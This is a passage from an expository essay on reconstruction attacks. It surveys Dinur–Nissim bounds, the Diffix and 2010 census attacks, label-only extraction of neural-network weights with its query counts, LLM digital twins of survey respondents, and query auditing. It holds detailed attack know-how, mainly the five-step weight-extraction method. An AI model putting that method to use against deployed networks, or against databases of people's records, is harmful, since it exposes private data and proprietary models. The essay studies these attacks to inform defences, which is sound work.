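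### A number of questions that someone could ask

The second theorem needs far fewer questions but more accurate answers. The verifier asks on the order of n random questions, each of which includes any given disposition with probability one half. If each count is off by at most E, then with high probability the verifier recovers all but a constant times E² of the dispositions. This helps the verifier only when E is well below √n, which is 100 for the example mind.

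The square root comes from how wrong guesses are eliminated by random questions. Suppose a guess is wrong about 2,500 dispositions. A random question includes about half of them, and the wrong 1s and wrong 0s partly cancel, so the guess's count typically differs from the true count by about 25, which is half the square root of 2,500. A guess fails if any of its counts is off by more than 2E. If E is 5, the limit is 10, so a few random questions are enough to eliminate this guess. The verifier needs thousands of questions because it has to eliminate all the bad guesses at once.

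Checking every string would take far too long, so the verifier lets each disposition take any value from 0 to 1 and looks for values whose totals fit all the answers. This is a linear program, a problem whose constraints are all straight-line, and computers can solve it efficiently even with many unknowns. The verifier then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

Dinur and Nissim's original version used on the order of n(log n)² questions. Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, reduced this to n questions that anyone can write down in advance, and replaced the linear program with a much faster calculation. Dwork, Smith and colleagues give a variant whose error limit is easy to work out.

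For this variant, the verifier pads the list with dummy 0s until its length N is a power of two, here 16,384. It divides the list into two groups in N different ways, chosen so that any two dispositions are in the same group in exactly half of the divisions. For each division, it asks for both groups' counts and subtracts the second from the first. To estimate a disposition, it adds up these differences, reversing the sign whenever that disposition was in the second group, and divides by N. Every other disposition cancels out because it is added as often as it is subtracted, so without errors the result is exactly 0 or 1.

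If each count is off by at most E, each difference is off by at most 2E. These errors could combine to make one estimate badly wrong, but not many, because the squared errors of all the estimates add up to at most (2E)². Rounding gives the wrong answer only when an estimate is off by at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to that sum, so at most 16E² dispositions can come out wrong. If the mind proves every count to within 5, the verifier needs about 33,000 counts and gets at least 96 percent of the dispositions right. At an error of 25, the limit is 10,000 mistakes, which is the total number of dispositions, so it guarantees nothing.

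A fixed margin of error therefore protects a short list better than a long one. For a list of 100 dispositions, an error of 5 is half the square root of the list's length, and this method guarantees nothing. For a list of 10,000, the same error is a twentieth of the square root. A mind that chose a margin of five after testing it on short questionnaires would badly overestimate how well it protects longer ones.

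The error a verifier can tolerate grows only slowly with the number of questions it asks. According to Dwork, Smith and colleagues, m random questions about n dispositions allow errors up to a constant times √(n log(m/n)). Going from two questions per disposition to 20,000 raises this limit less than fourfold. Dinur and Nissim also constructed ways of answering that preserve privacy with errors of roughly √n, so √n is close to the largest error at which these attacks work.

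Giving a few useless answers doesn't prevent reconstruction either. Dwork and Yekhanin describe an earlier result in which linear programming still reconstructs the data when about 24 percent of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided that the rest are accurate and the questions take a suitable form. A mind that proves its answers has less protection because it cannot lie, and if it sometimes answers only "between 0 and 5,000", the verifier can see which answers to ignore.

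### Exact counts and coin weighing

With exact counts, a verifier needs fewer questions than there are dispositions. This is the coin-weighing problem. Some of n coins are counterfeit and have a known wrong weight, so weighing any group on a spring scale reveals how many counterfeits it contains. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) covers how many weighings are enough to find the counterfeits if the weigher must choose them all beforehand. The number approaches 2n/log₂ n as n grows, a result that *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) credits to Erdős and Rényi, Lindström, and Cantor and Mills. For 10,000 dispositions, the formula gives about 1,500 exact counts.

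If 10,000 dispositions are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, most counts of them fall near the middle of the range. A standard entropy formula then gives at most about 7.7 bits per count, so recovering all the dispositions from a fixed list of questions takes at least 1,300 counts. If all 10,001 possible values of a count were equally likely, each count would carry 13.3 bits and about 750 would be enough.

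How much this helps depends on what the mind proves. If it publishes the count itself, one proof can reveal several bits, and a thousand partners who each requested two counts could together recover all 10,000 dispositions. If it proves only whether a count is above some cutoff, the verifier has to find the count by binary search, which takes up to 14 proofs for an exact count of all 10,000 dispositions and about 21,000 proofs for 1,500 such counts. Asking about each disposition directly would take only 10,000 proofs. No scheme that uses yes-or-no proofs can do better when the verifier starts out knowing nothing, because each proof reveals at most one bit on average.

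Approximate counts require even more proofs. Locating a count to within 5 takes about ten threshold proofs, so the 33,000 counts in Dwork, Smith and colleagues' attack would become about 330,000 proofs. Publishing only verdicts therefore slows the attack a great deal, but a verifier can still concentrate on a few hundred dispositions that matter.

*Reconstruction*, a worked example from the privacy software project OpenDP, shows how counts over groups can reveal facts about individuals. The attacker knows 13 other facts about each of 100 people in a US survey sample and wants to learn which of them are citizens. Exact counts of the citizens in 200 random groups reveal everyone's status. When the system adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each count, the attacker still gets 95 percent right.

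Rounding answers more coarsely can reveal more. The average count in the example is about 20. When the system rounds to the nearest 20, almost every answer is 20, and the attacker gets 55 percent right, which is worse than the 60 percent it would get by giving everyone the more common status. When the system rounds to the nearest 40, accuracy rises to 73 percent. About half the answers are now 0 and half are 40, so each shows whether the count is above 20. A cutoff protects least when it falls where the answer is hardest to predict, as it does here. These figures come from single runs and don't measure a general rate.

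### An attack on a commercial system

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried linear-programming reconstruction on Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak. Diffix answers any number of an analyst's counting questions about a private database, adding a little random noise to the answers. Its designers tried to prevent attacks by suppressing small counts, restricting the form of questions and adding more noise when a question had more conditions. Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could defeat it.

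The restrictions made random questions difficult, because listing the members of a random group takes many conditions and each one adds noise. Cohen and Nissim used the clients' identification numbers as a source of randomness. A typical question multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and selected the client if a certain digit passed a simple test. The resulting groups were random enough and took only a few conditions to describe.

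They tried to learn which loans had a particular status in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They worked on four ranges of identification numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 clients, and asked 3,500 questions about each range. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, well below the square roots of the group sizes, which run from 8.5 to 11.9. Because the noise had no strict upper limit, they used a linear program to find the values with the smallest total error.

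In a later analysis of the data the researchers had gathered, the program recovered every loan's status in all four ranges. During the contest itself, a slightly different program scored 100 percent on two ranges, 95 percent on another and 75 percent on the last. The researchers traced that failure to questions that needed more numerical precision than Diffix seemed to support. Without those questions, accuracy rose to 100 percent.

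In laptop simulations with 100 clients and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99 percent when the standard deviation of the noise reached 5 and below 95 percent when it reached 7. With a standard deviation of 4, accuracy passed 95 percent at 1,150 questions and 99 percent at 2,050. The size of the database made little difference.

The attack used the clients' identification numbers, which Aircloak had given to the contestants. In a further simulation, Cohen and Nissim showed an attacker might recover these as well. Their program found 11 of the 12 numbers in use within a range of 100, with no false identifications. Aircloak has since reported a fix, which Cohen and Nissim had not examined when they wrote. The design flaw that matters for minds is that the noise on each answer did not increase as an analyst asked more questions.

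### The 2010 census

A much larger test used counts already published from the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau had released more than 150 billion statistics, many of them about single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. The Bureau would not release individual records with this much geographic detail, but it assumed that tables of counts were safer. Its main protection for the tables was swapping some households' records between locations before counting them.

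Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. Their simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives the resident's race, another gives sex and age band, and a third shows that the resident is not Hispanic. Together they describe a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29, though no single table gives all of this. For larger blocks, the team treated every published count as an equation and used standard optimisation software to find a set of records that satisfied every equation.

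The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fitted the counts once the team grouped ages into the tables' bands. An attacker could confirm that no other set fitted by using public data alone. An earlier version of the study used 32 sets of tables and reached the same certainty for 83 million people. Adding two sets of tables about race raised the total by 14 million, though neither set identifies anyone by itself. This is cumulative leakage on a national scale, but it came from exact counts of slightly altered records, not from noisy counts.

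Muralidhar (2022) objected strongly to the Bureau's earlier accounts of this work in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues replied by calculating how different the reconstructions can be. They found that when ages are grouped into bands, at most 20.1 percent of records nationwide can differ from the true ones, and only in race or ethnicity. Exact ages remain uncertain for most adults, so Muralidhar's objection is stronger for reconstructions that include them.

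Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how well an attacker would do by guessing. The Bureau had reported that 46.48 percent of its reconstructed people matched someone in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Using simulated blocks of random people, they found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone 52.6 percent of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's result.

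Part of the Bureau's reply concerns how matches are counted. Most block tables give ages in bands, so a reconstruction must guess the exact year for most adults. When ages are compared by band, 91.9 percent of reconstructed records match the confidential ones. Abowd and colleagues also object that the simulation can match many guesses to the same real person, while their own method uses each person only once.

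Their more important reply is about who the attack exposes. They simulated an attacker who knows people's names, addresses, sexes and ages and wants to learn their race and ethnicity. They compared reconstruction with guessing the block's most common answer and with guessing at random in proportion to the block's population. The table gives the share of correct inferences. Its last column covers people who differ from their block's most common race or ethnicity, are the only person there of their sex and age band, and live in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

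| Method | Everyone | Unusual residents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

On average, reconstruction barely improves on the simplest guess, as Ruggles and Van Riper argue. But that guess only reveals what neighbours have in common, which an attacker could learn even if the person had never answered the census. For the 3.4 million unusual residents, the accuracy comes from their own answers. These figures assume an attacker with information about names, addresses and ages as good as the census's own. With commercial data from the time, the attack reached far fewer of these people but was just as accurate about those it reached.

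Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true. But when a block has only one possible reconstruction, the attacker can be certain about the published version of the records, although swapping leaves some doubt about the originals. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, by Dick, Dwork and colleagues, presents a separate attack that reconstructs records and ranks them by how likely they are to be real.

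The same distinction matters for a mind built from a known template. If each disposition has a 99 percent chance of matching the template, a verifier who copies the template makes about 100 mistakes. The attack using counts accurate to within 5 guarantees at most 400 mistakes, so recovering 96 percent of the dispositions could be worse than copying the template without asking anything. A verifier who knew the template would do better to look for the string closest to it that fits the answers. The verifier would then learn the dispositions in which this mind differs from its copies, which are probably the ones the mind most wants to hide.

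For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise calibrated to a fixed privacy budget. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, accuracy for the unusual residents fell to about 22 percent, close to proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households instead left accuracy above 76 percent.

The dispute has since reached government policy. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned added noise from the Bureau's statistics. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines) reproduces and criticises the order, which makes coarser categories the preferred alternative and lets the Bureau withhold figures only as a last resort. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Bureau may have to publish less as a result. Without noise, an agency can still limit reconstruction by publishing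 fewer or broader counts, and a mind that proved only exact statements could likewise prove fewer or broader ones.

### Where the theorems stop

Dwork and the computer scientist Aaron Roth summed up these results in a textbook, as quoted by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." How accurate the answers can be without destroying privacy depends on which questions the mind answers.

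The attacks need groups that cut across one another in many ways, so that every bad guess conflicts with at least one answer. A histogram's groups don't overlap at all, because it sorts items into separate groups and gives one count for each. If the mind divided its dispositions into 50 fixed groups of 200, moving a 1 within a group would change none of the counts. Threshold queries, which count the items below each of several cutoffs, are also less revealing, because moving a 1 a short way along the scale changes only the counts for the cutoffs it passes. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes that a database can answer both kinds privately with errors far smaller than √n. A mind could use this by offering every partner the same fixed groups. If each partner chose its own, the groups would soon cut across one another.

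Even errors larger than √n don't guarantee privacy. Dwork and colleagues describe tracing attacks, which aim only to determine whether a known person's data is in a database. In 2008 researchers did this with published averages from genetic studies, and the US National Institutes of Health then changed its rules for access to such statistics. Later work showed that tracing can succeed even when noise makes reconstruction impossible. Similarly, a verifier who knows the details of an event might be able to use averages over a mind's memories to work out whether the mind was there.

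The mind that secretly answers from half of its dispositions also prevents full reconstruction, but it does not protect the half it uses. If that half includes whether the mind would report a friend, enough accurate answers will reveal it.

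## Have networks or people been reconstructed from narrow answers?

Reconstruction theorems treat a secret as a string of bits. Neural networks and people are closer to minds, and researchers have tried to reconstruct both from narrow answers. Some try to recover a network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it does. Others try to predict behaviour, such as a person's answers to new questions. An attacker might instead want only one hidden fact, such as the example mind's capitulation threshold.

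Success with one of these aims is not evidence of success with another. Ten proofs can reveal the threshold to a verifier who knows none of the mind's parameters and can predict nothing else about it. An old friend may predict your choices well without knowing anything about your neurons. The parameters are the most useful to an attacker, because anyone who has all of them can run a copy of the mind and question it in private, where the original can't refuse or count the questions. The attacker would still have to test the copy to find the threshold, because the parameters don't show it directly.

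### How labels reveal weights

The simplest neural networks pass their input through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if not. Engineers call this last step ReLU. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The final layer scores every possible class, and a label-only service returns only the class with the highest score, such as "dog".

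A label is a narrow answer, but the places where the label changes contain much more information. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) explains why. The surface that separates two labels is flat as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, because the scores then change linearly with the input, and it bends where a neuron switches.

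Suppose a toy network takes two numbers, x and y, and has one neuron that computes max(0, x − 3). The network returns A if y is more than twice the neuron's value, and B otherwise. An attacker can fix x and use binary search to find the y where the label changes, which is 0 when x is 1 or 2, 2 when x is 4, and 4 when x is 5. The boundary is level up to x = 3 and then climbs, so a neuron must switch there. The attacker can't tell from the labels whether the network doubles max(0, x − 3) or uses max(0, 2x − 6) directly, but the two versions behave identically.

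On a larger network, the attack has five steps:

1. The attacker finds two inputs with different labels and searches between them for a point on the boundary.
2. It moves along the boundary until the boundary bends, and measures the tilt on each side of the bend.
3. It groups the bends that come from the same neuron. These all lie on one flat surface, and the tilt of that surface gives the neuron's weights, apart from a common factor.
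4. It works out on which side of the surface the neuron is active. This is the sign of the weights.
5. It calculates what the next layer receives and repeats the process there. Seen from the input, the surfaces of deeper neurons are crooked, but they are flat from the layer just before them.

The fourth step was the main obstacle for trained networks. The earlier method needed between 100 and 1,000 bends per neuron, and its developers had tested it on trained networks only with access to the networks' internals. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), by the same team, presents a method that needs fewer bends. On the active side of a bend, the neuron's own weights affect the tilt of the decision boundary, which leaves a statistical trace in measurements the attacker already has. In a test on a network with five hidden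 layers of 128 neurons, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per neuron, while the earlier method got 337 right from the same bends. Both methods had exact values for everything except the signs.

### What the full attack cost

In September 2026, the team used this method in the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. They attacked four networks, two that classify handwritten digits and two that classify clothing. Each had 784 inputs (one per pixel), ten possible labels, and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1 percent of random inputs.

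Ito and colleagues then gave each original and its copy 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise. The digit networks with four layers agreed with their copies on 98.5 percent of these inputs, and those with six layers agreed on 99.9 percent. For the clothing networks, the figures were 100 percent with four layers and 99.7 percent with six. Noise is a demanding test of whether two networks match across the whole input space, but it doesn't measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes.

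The first hidden layer of the digit networks has 16 neurons, each with 784 weights and a bias, for a total of 12,560 parameters. Each further hidden layer adds 272, and the output layer adds 170. The table compares these networks with one from another study, described below, in which the attacker saw the raw scores.

| Network (784 inputs, 10 classes) | Attacker sees | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
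|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hidden layers of 16 | Label | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 393,000 |
| 6 hidden layers of 16 | Label | 14,090 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |
| 2 hidden layers of 64 | Raw scores | 55,050 | 8.4 million | about 150 |

The two extra layers added only 544 parameters, but the attack needed 20 times as many queries. Almost all of them went into finding bends, at about 265,000 per bend in both networks. Many of these were probably used to measure the tilt of the boundary, which takes a separate search along each of the 784 input directions. The researchers collected 20,000 bends for the shallower network and 400,000 for the deeper one, because deeper neurons are harder to recover.

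Counting bits gives a much lower figure. A choice among ten labels carries at most 3.3 bits, so if each parameter is a 32-bit number, about 130,000 labels could in principle specify the smaller network. The attack used around 40,000 times as many, so the bit count is a poor forecast of how many queries an attack needs today. But it is the only firm lower limit of the two figures, because a better attack could need far fewer queries. Ito and colleagues name collecting bends more efficiently as the next problem to solve.

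### Where extraction fails

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that label-only extraction takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Their argument assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron fairly easily. In October 2025, Ito and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in some trained networks. Some neurons are active on almost every input, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switches one off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. A neuron that never switches off produces no bend.

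An attacker can't ignore a neuron that is always active, because its output affects every later layer. (A neuron that is never active contributes nothing, so it can be ignored.) Ito and colleagues infer the combined effect of an always-active neuron and the next layer from bends in that next layer. This gives a network that behaves like the original as long as the neuron stays active, although its individual weights may differ. The four networks in the 2026 experiment had no always-active neurons, so the experiment didn't test this method.

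The 2026 attack also relies on conditions that a real service might not meet. The attacker must know how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each, and must be able to submit any list of 784 numbers, including lists that don't correspond to a picture, and adjust the numbers in tiny steps. The network must calculate with high precision and consist only of fully connected ReLU layers.

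*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the first of these conditions. Its attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. If the guess is too high by three, the weights calculated for the next layer end in three zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. The method found the correct architecture of every network it was tested on, but it instead assumes that the attacker can see the raw scores, which is also generous. Carlini and colleagues have described how an attacker might infer the architecture from labels alone, but nobody has yet done so for a deep network.

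Extraction takes far fewer queries when a network returns raw scores, as the last row of the table shows, although the networks compared also differ in shape. A mind that proved exact numbers about itself instead of verdicts could reveal much more information per proof.

Label-only attacks have only partly recovered larger networks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, attacked a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the weights of the first two layers, apart from their signs, and of 26 neurons in the third, where they stopped. The number of queries rose from 21 million for the first layer to 1.8 billion for the second and 4.9 billion for the third.

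The attack was more successful on LeNet-5, a small image network whose early layers apply the same few weights to every part of the picture. It recovered all of these shared weights with about 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours. Billions of queries are therefore feasible when the attacker can run the network at full speed and nobody limits access.

### Predicting people from their earlier answers

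A person can't answer five billion questions, so researchers who study people test how much a few hundred answers reveal. They usually build a "digital twin" by giving a language model one person's answers and asking it to respond to new questions as that person would.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known public dataset for this purpose. The researchers asked 2,058 people in the United States 500 questions covering personality, reasoning, money and politics. They built the twins from the answers to 412 questions and held back the other 88, which were mostly classic experiments on biased judgement and questions about whether to buy a product. Two weeks after the last original survey, they asked the same people those 88 questions again.

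The twins scored 71.7 percent on the held-back questions. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent, and people's own second answers scored 81.7 percent against their first. These scores give partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83 percent. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached 88 percent of the human consistency score, but random guessing reaches 72 percent of it. The twins closed a little over half the gap between random guessing and human consistency.

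Some of that success didn't depend on the individual. One question asked whether people would take a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10 percent risk. About 45 percent of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of their simulated twins did. Hundreds of personal answers didn't override the language model's strong assumptions about what people say.

To separate the effect of personal information from that of general knowledge, a study has to compare digital twins with models given less information about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using 19 new studies of people from the same group, which measured 164 outcomes. Twins with a person's full history scored 74.8 percent. Twins with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 74.6 percent, a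 difference that could easily be chance. A model with no personal information scored 73.4 percent, and random answers scored 62.9 percent.

The model without personal information stands in for the typical answer, but the average of people's actual answers might score higher. If answers were spread evenly along a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 75 percent. An accuracy near that level is therefore weak evidence that a twin has captured anything personal.

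The full history did improve correlation, which measures how well twins put people in the right order on a question. Peng and colleagues found that it rose from 0.08 with no personal information to 0.15 with demographics and 0.20 with the full history. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins built from full histories might answer 3 and 5. Those answers are no closer on average, but they show which person feels less in control, which might be all an attacker needs to choose whom to threaten.

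### Does knowing more answers help?

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) varied the number of known answers. They used a long-running German survey covering work, family, health, housing and attitudes, and tested twins of 500 people on 183 held-back questions. They gave every twin 38 demographic facts and gave some up to 728 further answers. The table shows the results for one of their models, Qwen 3, when it received the answers as a dialogue and replied without a separate reasoning step.

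| Known answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65–66% | 0 |
| 38 | 70.6% | 0.27 |
| 220 | 70.6% | 0.25 |
| 402 | 73.2% | 0.35 |
| 584 | 75.4% | 0.43 |
| 766 | 76.2% | 0.50 |

For this model, the first 182 extra answers added nothing to accuracy, and the last 182 added less than one point. Across all models and settings, most of the gain also came in the middle of the range. The best twins reached an accuracy of 78.8 percent and a correlation of 0.59.

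Extra answers helped much more here than in Peng and colleagues' studies. A likely reason is that Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the held-back questions at random from the same survey, so a twin often had the person's answers to other questions on the same topic, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe earlier work by Park and colleagues, who built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, those twins matched people's answers 83 percent as well as people matched their own when asked again, against 74 percent for twins built from demographics alone.

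A Dutch study falls between these results. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones, and counted only exact matches. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers to the survey's regular questions. With background facts, it matched 50.7 percent. It matched 53.1 percent when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the specific earlier answers most relevant to each question.

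Jia and colleagues found that the twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and on people with common patterns of answers, and worst on people who gave rare answers. Reconstruction of the 2010 census worked better on unusual residents than on typical ones, because the counts it used included unusual residents' own answers, while twins fill gaps with typical answers. A prediction can therefore be right about most people and still miss what is unusual about any one of them, which is often what that person wants to hide.

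Reorganising the same data has brought only small gains. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) sorted each person's answers in *Twin-2K-500* into a profile of background, ways of deciding, and preferences. The profiles improved accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw answers for each of two models, and most of the gain came from the preferences.

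### Seven relevant answers

The number of known answers may matter less than how closely they relate to the question. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that choosing the questions people differed on most worked no better than choosing at random, but they didn't test choosing by relevance.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, did something close to this for one kind of yes-or-no choice. The *Twin-2K-500* survey asks people whether they would buy certain products at a given price, such as a 30-pack of juice pouches for $9.43. A language model proposed six traits that might affect these choices. Tests on 20 people and 20 products narrowed these to two, restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, which together drew on seven survey answers. The researchers then tried the method, without further changes, on 30 other people and 20 other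 products.

With those seven answers and a rule for using them, the model predicted 62.3 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 57.3 percent when it had the person's whole survey history. Measured against the answers people gave two weeks later, the figures were 62.6 and 55.8 percent. People matched their own earlier choices 85 percent of the time. The test was small, with 600 choices, but it suggests that a long history can make it harder for a model to pick out the few relevant answers.

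This is the closest any of these studies comes to inferring a single hidden fact, and the inference is weak. If yes and no were equally common and equally likely to be predicted wrongly, an accuracy of 62.3 percent would give about 0.04 bits of information about one purchase, while a proof of the answer itself would give a full bit. A verifier who wants to know whether the example mind would report a friend therefore learns far more from one proof about that disposition than from seven loosely related answers, unless those answers logically imply it.

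### What carries over to a digital mind

The extraction results show that narrow answers can expose the inside of a small network, but the extractions required billions of answers. At one proof per second, 5.3 billion proofs would take 169 years. Extraction needs only answers, not proofs, and a mind that sells its services might answer ordinary questions much faster. But an attacker would also need to vary its questions in tiny, precise steps, which is easy with a list of 784 numbers and much harder with a description of a situation. If the mind noticed the pattern, it could also lie in its ordinary answers, which it can't do in a proof.

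Zero-knowledge proofs could leak more than these experiments measure, because the program in a proof can read the committed state directly, whereas a label shows only how a network responds to an input. If a verifier could ask whether a given bit of a given parameter is 1, it could recover the smaller digit network with about 433,000 yes-or-no proofs and no geometry. The label-only attack is difficult partly because it can only ask for labels, and a mind that agreed to prove the output of any program would lose that protection.

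Even then, a short list of proofs could not expose a whole mind to a verifier who knew nothing about it beforehand. A thousand yes-or-no proofs could convey at most 31 parameters of 32 bits each. A verifier could rebuild a large mind from so few answers only if it already knew nearly everything about that mind, for instance from owning a close copy.

The studies of people suggest that such prior knowledge matters, since much of the twins' accuracy comes from what language models have already learned about how people usually answer. A verifier might have no comparable knowledge about an unfamiliar kind of digital mind, but it might have more about an emulated human or a mind built from a known template.

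People's inconsistent answers also limit how well they can be predicted. In *Twin-2K-500*, even participants' own earlier answers predicted their later ones with only about 82 percent accuracy. A program that reads a committed state without randomness would give the same verdict every time, so the human figure does not limit how accurately a verifier could predict a committed mind. No study has yet measured how accurate such predictions could be.

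## Can a mind refuse the questions that would reveal too much?

All the attacks described so far need answers, so the simplest defence is to withhold some. The mind keeps a record of everything it has proved. Before each new proof, it checks whether the answer, combined with the earlier ones, would expose something it wants to protect, and if so it refuses. Database researchers call this query auditing, and the program that decides is called the auditor.

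Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2008), in *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy*, describe auditing as checking past actions against an official policy. An offline auditor takes a finished list of questions and answers and reports whether they gave anything away. Under one test, from *Epistemic Privacy*, a past answer breached the privacy of a fact if it could have made some user more confident of that fact, given what they might already have known. An answer that could only have made users less confident passes.

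An offline auditor can look at all the private data, as long as the questioner never sees its report. But it only detects leaks after they happen, and a mind can't take back a proof. An online auditor can prevent leaks by deciding whether to allow each answer, but the questioner sees every decision.

### Why a refusal can give the secret away

Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give a standard example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three private numbers, and its auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them exactly. A user asks for the sum and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses.

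If the largest number were 7, or any other number above 5, the auditor could have said so, because the user wouldn't know which of the three it was. The largest can't be below 5, because then the sum would be less than 15. Only an answer of 5 would justify a refusal, so by following its own rule the auditor has revealed that all three numbers are 5.

A mind that proves only harmless answers and otherwise refuses also leaks information through its refusals. Suppose it protects its capitulation threshold by answering only if at least 100 of the 1,024 levels would remain possible. A verifier asks whether the threshold is above 1,000. If it isn't, 1,000 levels remain and the mind proves the answer. If it is, only 24 remain and the mind refuses, so the verifier can infer that the threshold is one of those 24.

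Refusals can also reveal more when combined with later answers. In another of Nissim's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone narrow a number to a range one unit wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. An auditor that records its answers but not its refusals would treat the second question as safe.

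Kenthapadi, in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that an attacker could use some earlier auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database. For example, suppose all the numbers differ and the attacker asks for the largest of four. The auditor answers, since any of the four could be the largest. The attacker then asks for the largest of the first three. If the answer is the same as before, the auditor gives it. If it is lower, giving it would reveal that the fourth number is the largest of the four, so the auditor refuses. But the attacker can infer this from the refusal.

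If the auditor answers, the attacker asks about the first two numbers, and a refusal reveals the third. Each of these refusals occurs in a quarter of randomly chosen groups of four, so the attacker learns one number exactly from half of the groups, or one in eight of all the numbers in the database.

### Deciding without looking

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2014), in *Denials leak information*, propose a fix called simulatable auditing. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a new question from that question and the past questions and answers, without looking at the new question's true answer. It refuses if any answer consistent with its past answers would be a breach.

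After giving the sum of three numbers as 15, the auditor checks what their maximum could be. A maximum of 5 would reveal that all three numbers are 5, so the auditor refuses to give the maximum. It would also refuse if the numbers were 3, 5 and 7, so the user learns nothing from the refusal.

The auditor's decision to answer or refuse depends only on the history of questions and answers, so it is the same for every database that fits the answers so far. A refusal therefore can't rule out any of those databases. This resembles the definition of zero knowledge, in which a simulator that lacks the secret can produce everything the verifier sees. Here the verifier can run the auditor's program and predict each refusal without asking the question.

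Some kinds of question are easy to audit in this way. If the data are real numbers of any size, whether a list of sums determines one of those numbers depends only on which numbers each sum includes, not on the totals. An auditor can therefore block difference attacks on such data without looking at the numbers.

Queries for a maximum are harder to audit because whether an answer reveals too much depends on the answer, but Kenthapadi and colleagues found a simulatable auditor for them too. It has to test finitely many possible answers, because the risk depends only on where the new maximum would fall among the earlier ones.

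The drawback of a simulatable auditor is that it refuses many harmless questions. In the attack on groups of four, it gives the largest of the four numbers and then always refuses to give the largest of the first three, even though that answer would have revealed no number exactly in three cases out of four.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) instead describes an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and takes it into account when checking later questions. In the example with numbers from 0 to 100, the auditor would record that the first two numbers lie near one end of the range and detect that the next sum could reveal which end. The method covers sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, but it requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

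### When is a secret exposed?

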